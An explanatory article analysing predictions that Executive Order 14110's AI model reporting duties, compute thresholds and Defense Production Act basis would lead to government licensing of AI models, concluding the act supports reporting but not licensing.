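# Predictions that Executive Order 14110's reporting duties would lead to AI licensing

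## Calls to license AI models before the order, 2023

US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest AI models to report to the federal government, and it started work on a rule that would require cloud companies to identify foreign customers who train such models. Critics and some supporters predicted that these duties would lead to licensing, under which nobody could train or release a powerful model without government permission. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

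The causal forecast is that the order's reporting duties would themselves lead to licensing, while the broad forecast is that the United States would come to license AI models by any route. The order's revocation matters a great deal to the causal forecast but much less to the broad one, because some government control over model releases appeared in 2026 under the president who had revoked the order.

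An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can bind private companies only where the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president power over them. An agency that wants to put new duties on companies normally first publishes a proposed rule, a draft regulation on which anybody may comment, and later makes a binding rule or drops the draft.

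Regulating only the largest AI models requires a way to identify them. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as an addition, on two numbers. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper of July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues suggested a possible threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, and estimated that a training run of that size would cost nearly $100 million or more in computing alone. The main advantage of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts. Its drawback is that algorithms improve, so the same number of FLOP can train a more capable model each year.

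### From disclosure to licensing

Governments' tools for dealing with a risky technology differ in what they let an official forbid. Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March, at a cost of about $200 million.

Under voluntary disclosure, Larkfield publishes whatever it likes about the model, or nothing. The government may forbid nothing and may not punish silence.

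A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give the government information. Larkfield must now tell an agency about the run, and the agency can penalise a missing or false report but cannot stop the run. Even if an official reads the report on 20 February and is alarmed, Larkfield can still start the run on 1 March. Such duties are common. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the annual and quarterly reports that companies must file under US securities law.

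Registration requires Larkfield to enter itself or its model on an official list before going ahead. The government may forbid an unregistered run, but it cannot turn Larkfield away as long as the agency must accept every complete form. If the agency can strike a company from the register, however, registration works much like a licence. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American stock markets, can revoke a company's registration, which effectively ends public trading in its shares.

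Under mandatory testing before release, Larkfield may train its model freely but must test it, or let outsiders test it, before the public gets access. The government may forbid the release of an untested model. If Larkfield only has to submit the results, the government cannot stop it from releasing a model with alarming scores, but if the model has to pass, the testing rule is a licensing rule for releases.

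Licensing forbids an activity until the government approves it, and the government can refuse, attach conditions or withdraw approval. Under licensing, Larkfield's chips would stay idle on 1 March unless a permit had arrived. A licence can cover training, release or both. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and give three American examples. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews drugs in stages, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and a further licence to run it. Licensed firms nearly always have to report to their regulators too, but an industry can have reporting duties for decades without licensing.

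Licensing can also be de facto, meaning that no law requires approval but companies wait for it in practice because going ahead without it would hurt them. Suppose Larkfield has only a duty to report, and an official reads its report and calls to say the department would prefer a delay. Larkfield sells software to that department, so it delays the training run even though the government has not forbidden it.

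### Why licensing was on people's minds

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and its more capable model GPT-4 in March 2023. That same month, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, senators of both parties said Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and that they did not want to repeat the mistake, according to a rush transcript published the same day (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

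A more technical reason to consider requiring permission in advance was that reporting duties and fines take effect after something has happened, which may be too late with AI models. Anderljung and colleagues gave the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Researchers could apply for access to its weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, against Meta's terms, and a fine would not have recovered them. Anderljung and colleagues also pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, and that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is on the market.

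The public did not seem hostile to the idea either. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that put support at 70 percent. Polls about a hypothetical agency are weak evidence of what voters would accept from a real one, but these gave politicians little reason to fear opposition from voters.

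### Who asked for licences, and for what

The best-known request came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which would itself have needed a licence. He told the senators at the May hearing that the government might consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. When Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, later asked each witness for specific reforms, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences and enforce safety standards. He also wanted tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, and independent audits. The agency could be American or global, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).

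Altman said that a compute threshold would be the easiest way to define which models need a licence, and that it would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named the ability to manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He wanted licences for models approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, rather than for the models of the day. He thought reaching that point might take a long time.

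Others at the hearing went further than he did. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any system reached about 100 million people, and for an agency that could recall products. Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though when Graham pressed her she allowed that some tools might need a licence.

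Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, followed on 25 May with a policy paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It proposed a new agency to license developers of highly capable models, and also called for licences for operators of the large data centres that run them. Under these proposals, Larkfield would have needed a permit for its model and a licensed data centre to run it in.

Anderljung and colleagues examined the idea in detail in July. The 24 listed authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although a note on the first page says that they did not necessarily endorse every claim. Under their scheme, a developer would need a licence to widely deploy a new frontier model, meaning a highly capable general-purpose model that could pose severe risks to public safety. To get and keep the licence, the developer would have to show that it met a set of safety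 standards.

They added that a licence for deployment alone might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally for months, and some models may never go on general sale. A developer might therefore also need a licence to train, with conditions such as protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new run. They cited the precedents of experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing, and the federal programme that controls who may hold dangerous pathogens.

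Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches seemed inadequate. They wrote that licensing the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They suggested that governments could immediately support safety standards and consider reporting requirements and other ways to see more of what developers were doing.

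On 8 September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had chaired the May hearing, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published the last major proposal before the order, a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body and hold a licence if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, they would have to run programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The framework was much broader than Altman's proposal, as it would have covered a model already on the market and some systems because of their use, whatever their size.

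### Early objections

From the first day, people who otherwise liked the idea of licences complained that they protect incumbents. Asked about the dangers of a new agency, Marcus named regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it oversees. He said rules might be so burdensome that "only the big players can do it". Senator Cory Booker worried about how few companies already controlled the technology. Altman conceded part of the point, saying that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that rules a company like his could handle but a smaller one could not were a real danger.

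His remedy was the threshold, which would exempt startups, researchers and open-source projects and cover the largest companies. That is reasonable for the first year, but after that it depends on where the threshold is set. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a compute threshold might fall over time by formula, to keep up with better algorithms. Each cut would bring in companies that were previously exempt. They also saw a risk that regulators would interpret "dangerous capabilities" more and more broadly, which they called regulatory creep. How well an exemption protects small developers therefore depends on the procedure for changing it.

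Open models, whose weights anyone may download, are harder to license, because a licence holder has to be able to stop if the government withdraws the licence, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advised developers to keep the ability to roll a model back, for instance by delaying open release until the model looked sufficiently safe. They also noted that someone could download an open model from below the compute threshold and train it further until it passed it. As a possible fix, they suggested some minimal requirements for the open release of models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. Altman had promised to leave models that small alone, and developers of open models had good reason to be nervous.

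In May, Hawley objected to regulatory agencies in general, saying that the industries they were supposed to oversee usually ended up controlling them. He proposed letting people who had been harmed sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. By September, Hawley had backed a framework that included both a licensing body and the right to sue. Blumenthal told the witnesses that their companies would outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

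Anderljung and colleagues warned that the power to hold back a model could serve narrow political interests, or a corrupt or authoritarian government. This danger got little attention at the hearing. They offered no solution, saying only that where to place the authority and how to check it needed thorough treatment.

Microsoft, the head of OpenAI and a bipartisan pair of senators all called for a new body with the power to refuse licenses for AI models. Biden's order of 30 October contained no licensing scheme. A president has little scope to create such a body alone, and Mark and Scher conclude that approval regulation for AI would need new legislation from Congress. The order did require developers of the largest models to file reports, but they did not have to wait for a response.

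## What the order of October 2023 required developers to report

Executive Order 14110 runs to about 20,000 words, most of them instructions to federal agencies. The duties on AI developers take up a few paragraphs of section 4.2 in the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Biden cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense and collect information from it. He gave the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports on AI models and on the computing clusters that can train them. The order bound only Raimondo, and companies owed nothing until she imposed the duties. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's client alert, nevertheless described them as direct obligations on private companies.

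### Who had to report, and what

The duty to report on models applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" them, so it could start before a training run did. Larkfield, the imaginary company with a run planned for 1 March, would probably have owed a report once it had a budget and a start date. But the order did not define intent, so a company that was only thinking about a larger model could not have been sure whether it had to report.

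The duty to report computing clusters, which are sets of machines linked closely enough to work on one job, applied to more kinds of owner. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report it, so a university might have had to report one. If Larkfield rented its machines, their owner would have reported the cluster and Larkfield would have reported the model. A separate part of section 4.2 dealt with cloud companies' foreign customers.

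Developers had to give the government information about:

- any current or planned work on training, developing or producing the models, including the physical and cyber security around the training process
- who owned and who possessed the model weights, and how the company protected them
- how the models had performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives, such as fixing weaknesses that the tests had exposed

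Cluster owners owed much less. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had.

In a red-team test, testers deliberately attack or misuse a system to find its flaws. Biden wanted companies to report tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, which had 270 days to write it. Companies might have to start reporting about six months before that, so he added an interim rule. Until the guidance existed, a company had to report the results of any red-team testing it had done on whether a model

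- made it easier for terrorists and other non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- could copy or spread itself.

Some early readers thought companies would have to run such tests. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published the day after the signing, had the subtitle "Foundation models larger than GPT-4 will get mandatory red-team testing." But the interim rule covers only testing "that the company has conducted", so if Larkfield had never tested its model for biological risks, it would have had no results to report. The wording for the period after NIST's guidance is more ambiguous, because it requires companies to report a model's performance in relevant tests, which seems to imply that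 there will be some. Even that wording does not require companies to run or pass a test.

### Which models counted

The order called the models in question "dual-use foundation models", meaning roughly large general-purpose models that could also do serious harm. Under section 3(k), such a model is trained on broad data and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It generally uses self-supervision, meaning it learns by predicting hidden parts of its data, such as the next word in a text, without people labelling the data first. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, which for practical purposes are the same as weights. It also shows, or could easily be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", to the national economy or to public health.

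The definition gave three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model, so a chatbot that refused every question about pathogens would still count if the underlying model could answer them.

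The last part of the definition is the most important, and it is very hard to apply before a model exists. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough. Section 4.2(b) therefore set interim thresholds based on computing power. Until the Secretary set her own conditions, she had to require reports for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

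Law firms disagreed about whether a model that passed a threshold also had to pose a serious risk for the reporting duties to apply. Covington told clients that it did. Morrison Foerster thought it likely that any model above a threshold automatically counted as dual-use. On Covington's reading, Larkfield could have trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then argued that it did not have to report because the model was harmless.

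The biological threshold supports Morrison Foerster's reading, at least in part. A model trained mainly on DNA would usually fail the definition, because its training data is not broad and it has little use outside biology. If a model had to meet both the definition and the threshold, the lower threshold for biological models would have covered almost nothing, and there would have been little apparent reason to include it. The thresholds probably served in place of the definition until the Secretary replaced the thresholds.

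### The arithmetic of the thresholds

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the order contained the first compute threshold in actual use. Anderljung and colleagues had floated the same figure, 10^26, in July, and the Commerce Department used it again in its January 2025 export rule for model weights. No known model had reached it in October 2023. Henshall cited an estimate that GPT-4 had used about a fifth as much computing power, and a senior official told reporters that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market", according to CIO Dive. Officials expected it to catch the next generation, which was reasonable because the computing power behind leading models had been doubling about every six months. At that pace, a fivefold gap closes in about 14 months.

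The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. Training GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, which Morrison Foerster calculated was about 318 times less than the general threshold. Training a model on biological data with the same amount of computing would have taken about three times the biological threshold.

The order set the reporting threshold for models by the total number of operations used in training, and the threshold for clusters by speed. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. CIO Dive mixed up the two measures when it gave the model threshold as 10^26 operations per second, which is a million times the speed of a reportable cluster.

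Dividing the total by the speed gives the shortest time in which such a cluster could train a reportable model:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Larkfield's run of 2 × 10^26 operations would take about 23 days, and a run at the biological threshold would take about 17 minutes. These are minimum times, because chips spend part of any real run waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum speed, the 11.6-day run would take 29 days. A cluster with a tenth of the threshold speed would need at least 116 days for that run, so a company could have trained a reportable model without having a reportable cluster. A company could also have split its machines between two data centres, each below the threshold.

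The number of chips in a reportable cluster depends on how one counts an operation. NVIDIA gives several speeds for its H100, the leading AI chip at the time, depending on the number format and whether the chip uses sparsity. A format with fewer bits per number is faster but less precise. With sparsity, the chip skips multiplications by zero, which doubles its rated speed if the model has enough zeros in the right places.

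| How the H100 counts operations | Rated speed (operations per second) | Chips needed for 10^20 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers, no sparsity | 0.99 × 10^15 | about 101,000 |
| 16-bit numbers with sparsity, or 8-bit numbers without | 1.98 × 10^15 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit numbers with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | about 25,300 |

Morrison Foerster put the figure at around 50,000 chips with 16-bit numbers, which is right only with sparsity. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, rates the H100 by its 8-bit speed without sparsity, which also gives about 50,500. The order named no number format, so the owner of 70,000 H100s would have been above the threshold by one common method and below it by another. A literal reading of "theoretical maximum" could support the figure in the bottom row, although the maximum had to be for training, where developers seldom use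 sparsity. A sensible range is therefore 50,000 to 100,000 chips.

Thresholds like these tempt companies to stay just below them. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told Henshall that developers might look for ways to get similar performance with less computing, particularly if reporting put their trade secrets at risk. Morrison Foerster compared this to American export controls on chips, which led the H100's manufacturer to design products just under the limit. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, three critics of AI licensing, thought that burdensome reports might split the market into very large models and models just under the threshold. They also doubted that any such threshold could predict how risky an individual model was. Once a developer has released a model's weights, other people can retrain it to behave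 very differently using far fewer than 10^26 operations.

### Who could change the thresholds

The Commerce Secretary could replace all these numbers without asking Congress. Section 4.2(b) required her to define the technical conditions for models and clusters, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly as needed. It set no minimum threshold and did not require the new conditions to be based on computing power. Covington warned clients that the Secretary might expand the range of models covered. Understanding AI wrote that covering more models would be relatively easy once the legal framework was in place.

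The reporting duty could also have reached more companies if the Secretary had left the threshold unchanged. Computing gets cheaper, so each year more companies can afford a run of 10^26 operations. To keep smaller firms out, the Secretary would have had to raise the threshold from time to time.

Section 4.2(b) let the Secretary change the technical conditions that decided which developers and clusters had to report, but it did not let her require them to apply for permission. If she had lowered the threshold to 10^24, many more companies would have had to report, but they still would not have needed government approval.

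### What a developer could do after reporting

Section 4.2 created a reporting duty rather than a licensing rule, because it required no approval or waiting period and gave the Secretary no power to stop a training run or a release. It did not prohibit publishing the weights, although Understanding AI said it was unclear whether developers above the threshold could do so, since the duty to report on how the weights were protected seemed to assume that they were secret. The section named no penalty for failing to report, so any penalty would have had to come from the Defense Production Act.

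People who disagreed about regulating AI agreed that the order did not require licenses. Narayanan and colleagues were relieved by this. The blogger thezvi, who called the compute thresholds reasonable and conservative, wrote in *On the Executive Order* that a developer using more than 10^26 operations had to report the training run and its safety precautions but could "do what you want".

It was less clear what the government would do about an alarming report, because section 4.2 does not cover this. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would follow if a model failed its safety tests. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block the release or even order the company to delete the model. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force,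 thought this would stretch the law.

### Wording that left room for more

Some of the order's reporting duties could still be read as the beginnings of a licensing system. Developers had to report "on an ongoing basis", which would have given the government a continuing relationship with each of them. They also had to describe planned training runs, and an agency can forbid a run only if it knows about it in advance. With regular early warning, officials could press a company before each run, and de facto licensing might begin that way. But a duty to keep information up to date is ordinary, and the securities filings described earlier work in much the same way.

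The order referred to "safety objectives" but, as Morrison Foerster pointed out, did not specify them. If an agency had later defined them, the reports would have shown which companies fell short, and it would have been natural to ask why those companies could still release their models.

Biden's officials described the duties as broader than the text made them. The White House's public fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), said the measures would ensure that AI systems were safe "before companies make them public". Section 4.2 does not require anything to happen before release. The day after the signing, Raimondo told CNBC that companies would have to describe their safety precautions and "allow us to judge whether that's enough", Henshall reported. The order gave her no standard to judge by and no power to act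 on her judgment. Critics could fairly take her remark as a sign of what the administration wanted, but it is poor evidence of what section 4.2 required.

The wording that best supports the critics is outside section 4.2. Section 4.4 gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to report to the president on how AI might contribute to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The report had to include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might present such risks, and a licence to train or publish would have been one obvious recommendation. Section 4.6 gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public about models with widely available weights and to send the president policy and regulatory recommendations. Biden was therefore at least considering rules on training and release when he signed the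 order. But he had asked only for recommendations, and any rule based on them would have needed its own legal authority.

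## Whether the Defense Production Act could support a licence

Biden based the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act (DPA), passed early in the Korean War. If the act had let a president forbid a company to train or release a model, Biden or a successor could have turned them into a licensing requirement with another order. Otherwise, licensing would have needed a different law.

### The powers in the act

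The original Defense Production Act also let the president requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate loans, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress let those four powers expire in 1953 and kept Titles I, III and VII.

Title I lets the president require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before other customers' orders. Trump used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to get ventilators from General Motors and General Electric. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must first find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs in another way without badly disrupting the civilian market. An official could in principle have put a Pentagon order for AI chips ahead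 of Larkfield's, delaying the company's run of 1 March. That is probably as close as the act comes to stopping a training run, and it falls far short of a licence, because Title I would give officials no say over what Larkfield trained on the chips once it had them.

Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to support companies that produce things the country needs for its defense. Title VII contains definitions, rules for voluntary agreements between competitors, and the power to gather information.

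Title VII's one real power of refusal, added in 1988, lets the president block a foreign takeover of an American company if the deal threatens national security. Biden could therefore have stopped a foreign buyer from acquiring Larkfield, but the act gives the president no similar power over a company's own research or products.

### What Section 705 allows

The order cited the act as a whole, but Section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555) is the provision that fits the reporting duties. It lets the president obtain information from any person and require them to file reports and keep records. The president may also inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. The president can make these demands by regulation, subpoena or other means.

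The main limit is the purpose of the request, because the information the President seeks must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the act and of orders issued under it. According to an amendment note on govinfo, Congress added in 2003 that the power includes studies of how well American industry could support the national defense.

Anyone who willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in jail, or both, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The fine would have been at most 0.005 percent of Larkfield's $200 million run, so the threat of jail matters more. People who receive a subpoena may bring a lawyer. The government must keep confidential information secret unless secrecy would harm the national defense, and an official who willfully leaks it faces the same penalties. Developers had reason to care about confidentiality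 because the order asked them how they protected their model weights.

In the industry studies, officials survey the companies in a sector to find weak points in its supply chain. In November 2026, for example, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities, according to Newsroom America. It was meant to identify which costs and delays in getting parts qualified were holding back additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, in the defense industry. The Commerce Department also started with a survey when it approached AI developers in 2024.

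Some of the order's questions, such as who owns large computing clusters and how fast they are, were ordinary questions about industrial capacity. The legal objections are strongest for questions much further from that subject, such as whether a model makes it easier to develop a biological weapon.

### Objections to using the act for AI

Ashley Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025) sets out the objections in detail. Mehra, then a student at Yale Law School, wrote it for the Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, shortly before Trump revoked the order. She accepts that Section 705 is worded broadly and would give a president a lot of discretion over reports. But she argues that the reports must still serve the act's purpose, which is to ensure the country has enough of the goods and services its defense requires.

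On that reading, AI model testing is the wrong subject for the act. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra puts the market's revenue at more than $214 billion in the year or so after the order. She also objects that the order targeted abstract knowledge, whereas earlier presidents had used the act for things like minerals, vaccines and masks. She sees no clear connection between the risks of fraud, bias and lost jobs cited in the order and national defense, which the act defines as military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

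The point about fraud, bias and jobs is weak because the passages she quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. The reports required under section 4.2 covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that could copy themselves. Those subjects fit homeland security and critical infrastructure fairly well, especially as the act counts "cyber-based" systems as infrastructure. The section also presented the reports as a way to ensure a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI, including for national defense.

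Her point about supply is harder to answer. The Pentagon learns very little about whether it can buy enough supplies from a test of whether a chatbot could help a terrorist. Mehra suspects that the reports were really meant to inform future regulation, which is a reasonable inference from the questions. She would have a court look for a "nexus", or clear connection, between the order and the purposes of the act. She takes this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Bill Clinton had based on a law about government purchasing. The cluster reports would probably have passed, but it is hard to say whether the red-team results would have.

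Mehra next objects that there was no emergency. She argues that presidents had used the act for active or foreseeable crises, such as the Korean War, the oil shortages of the 1970s and the COVID-19 pandemic, while Biden was guarding against speculative harms. Her history is mostly right, although Ronald Reagan used the act for research into fiber optics and microelectronics for weapons. Her legal argument is weaker, because the act says, in a passage she quotes, that it also applies in peacetime.

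A bill now before Congress also suggests that the act does not require an emergency. The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would let the president use Title I only after declaring a national emergency or natural disaster, or during a public health emergency, a condition there would be little reason to add if the law already contained it. The bill's changes to the information-gathering power would mainly raise fines, to as much as $100,000, and bar its use to collect sensitive personal information.

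The last objection is that a president who can demand reports from AI companies under this act will go on to claim more powers. It matters most for the prediction of licensing. Mehra does not predict licences, but she describes a law whose uses keep expanding. In 1950 "national defense" meant military and atomic energy programmes. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She thinks presidents then went further than the text allows. Trump directed meat-processing plants to stay open during the pandemic, and Biden used the act to speed up production of baby formula.

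Presidents have continued to widen their use of the act since she wrote. In July 2025 the rare-earth miner MP Materials announced that the Defense Department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock. The department relied on a section of the act that does not mention buying shares. In April 2026 Trump used the act to support natural gas. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported on money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a report for the Hudson Institute, another think tank, Schadlow writes that presidents have used the act in hundreds of ways, "some directly defense-related, and some less so".

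The critics were right that presidents stretch the act, but presidents have mostly done so by using powers it plainly contains, such as spending money or prioritizing orders, for purposes Congress may not have had in mind. Biden's reporting duties fit that pattern, as he used an old power to collect information on a new subject. Licensing would have required a kind of power that the act does not mention. The share purchase comes closer to that, since the government claimed a new method as well as a new purpose. In 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the act against the AI developer Anthropic.

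Mehra, a sympathetic reader of the act, suggests that a president could lawfully use it to require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter cyberattacks by foreign adversaries, if the order addressed a specific threat. This requirement would go well beyond the duties in Section 4.2. She does not say which title of the act would support it, and Section 705 would not.

### Asking and forbidding

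The main reply to the prediction is that Section 705 only covers fact-finding. It lets the president obtain information, require reports, inspect, take testimony and administer oaths. Officials alarmed by Larkfield's report could demand more documents, send inspectors or question its chief executive under oath, but the section gives them no power to approve or forbid the run. Charles Blanchard, the former Air Force lawyer, similarly said that blocking a release would stretch the law.

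The takeover provision supports this reading. When Congress wanted the president to be able to block takeovers under the act, it said so explicitly. Congress also let the act's harshest powers over private business lapse in 1953. A court would find it odd if a section about records and testimony contained an unnoticed power to refuse permission across a whole industry.

A rule about timing would be harder to classify. Suppose the Commerce Department had required Larkfield to report 90 days before any large training run. Section 705 might support such a rule, since the president can decide when he needs information. If Larkfield had wanted to start sooner, it would have had to wait or risk penalties. But it could have started after 90 days whether or not officials liked the report, so the rule would have been a reporting duty with a waiting period rather than a licence.

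The Act's text does not rule out de facto licensing, because inspections and testimony take up a company's time and officials could use them as pressure. That risk depends on how officials behave, and it exists under any law that lets them request information.

### The courts and the First Amendment

A president who claimed a licensing power anyway would have run into the major questions doctrine. Under this rule, courts will not read a statute as giving the executive power over a matter of great economic or political importance unless Congress clearly granted it. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the leading case, the Supreme Court said courts should "hesitate before concluding that Congress meant to confer such authority". Nine days after Biden signed the order, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) described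 the doctrine as a speed limit on using "old statutes to do new and bold things".

Mehra thinks that courts might have applied the doctrine to the reporting duties themselves. She gives no figure for their cost, but argues that compliance could delay products, and cites the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 as a sign of the subject's political importance. The doctrine seems a poor fit for the reports, which were paperwork for a handful of companies, each planning to spend $100 million or more on a single model. It fits a licence much better, because a refusal could stop such a project altogether. Mark and Scher think that AI licensing would need new legislation partly because of this doctrine.

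If judges limit the act as strictly as Mehra hopes, they would also use the doctrine to block the step from reports to licences. The Supreme Court set a precedent during the Korean War, which had prompted the act, when it ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills. Anyone who expected the order to lead to licensing by executive action had to assume that the courts would be more lenient, or that no company would sue.

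Courts sometimes defer to a president on national security. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from several countries, and Mehra thinks an AI order aimed at foreign threats might get similar treatment. But the immigration law in that case expressly allowed the president to suspend the entry of foreigners, while Section 705 does not expressly allow the president to suspend AI development or any other activity. Deference would therefore help much more with an order asking AI companies about foreign hackers than with one forbidding a training run.

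The First Amendment is a further obstacle, though a lower one than it may seem. A rule that stops people from publishing something until an official approves it is a prior restraint. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, which suppress particular information, from administrative ones, which are permit systems with procedural safeguards. Courts presume that the classic kind is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, but they accept the administrative kind more readily. Mark and Scher put the licensing of model releases in the administrative category, but think that a scheme for classifying AI research as secret would fall under the stricter test.

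It is also unclear whether a model counts as speech. The nearest precedent is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein needed a government licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, because the law treated encryption software as a kind of weapon for export. He argued that the licence was a prior restraint, and a district court agreed that software could be speech. On appeal, according to Mark and Scher, the Ninth Circuit did not extend speech protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people do not normally read. They infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The case does not bind other courts.

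Mark and Scher conclude that the greatest difficulty for licensing would be administrative, because even an agency authorized by Congress would have to follow rulemaking procedures that may be too slow for AI. They allow that emergency powers might let a president restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. Congress had also long ago given the executive branch the power to license exports, and the Commerce Department used that power for model weights in January 2025. A president who wanted to control AI models without Congress therefore had other laws to use, at least one of them more promising than the DPA.

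### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950. Congress missed the deadline of 30 September 2025, and those provisions lapsed. This had no effect on the reporting duties in Biden's order, because Trump had revoked the order eight months earlier.

A law of November 2025 revived the act until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense bill then extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the service's February 2026 update. The latest extension, in a temporary spending law, moves the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to the law's text in the Congressional Record on govinfo. The Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production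 Starts* (2026) reported. Trump signed it on 2 September, so the act did not lapse this time.

As of November 2026, Titles I, III and VII of the act are in force, including Section 705, which a president could still use to demand reports from AI developers but not to license them. H.R. 7688 would extend the act to 2031 and create a subcommittee to study technologies that matter to national defense, including AI. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April. In June, Representative Davidson of Ohio proposed adding it to the annual defense bill, in an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026).

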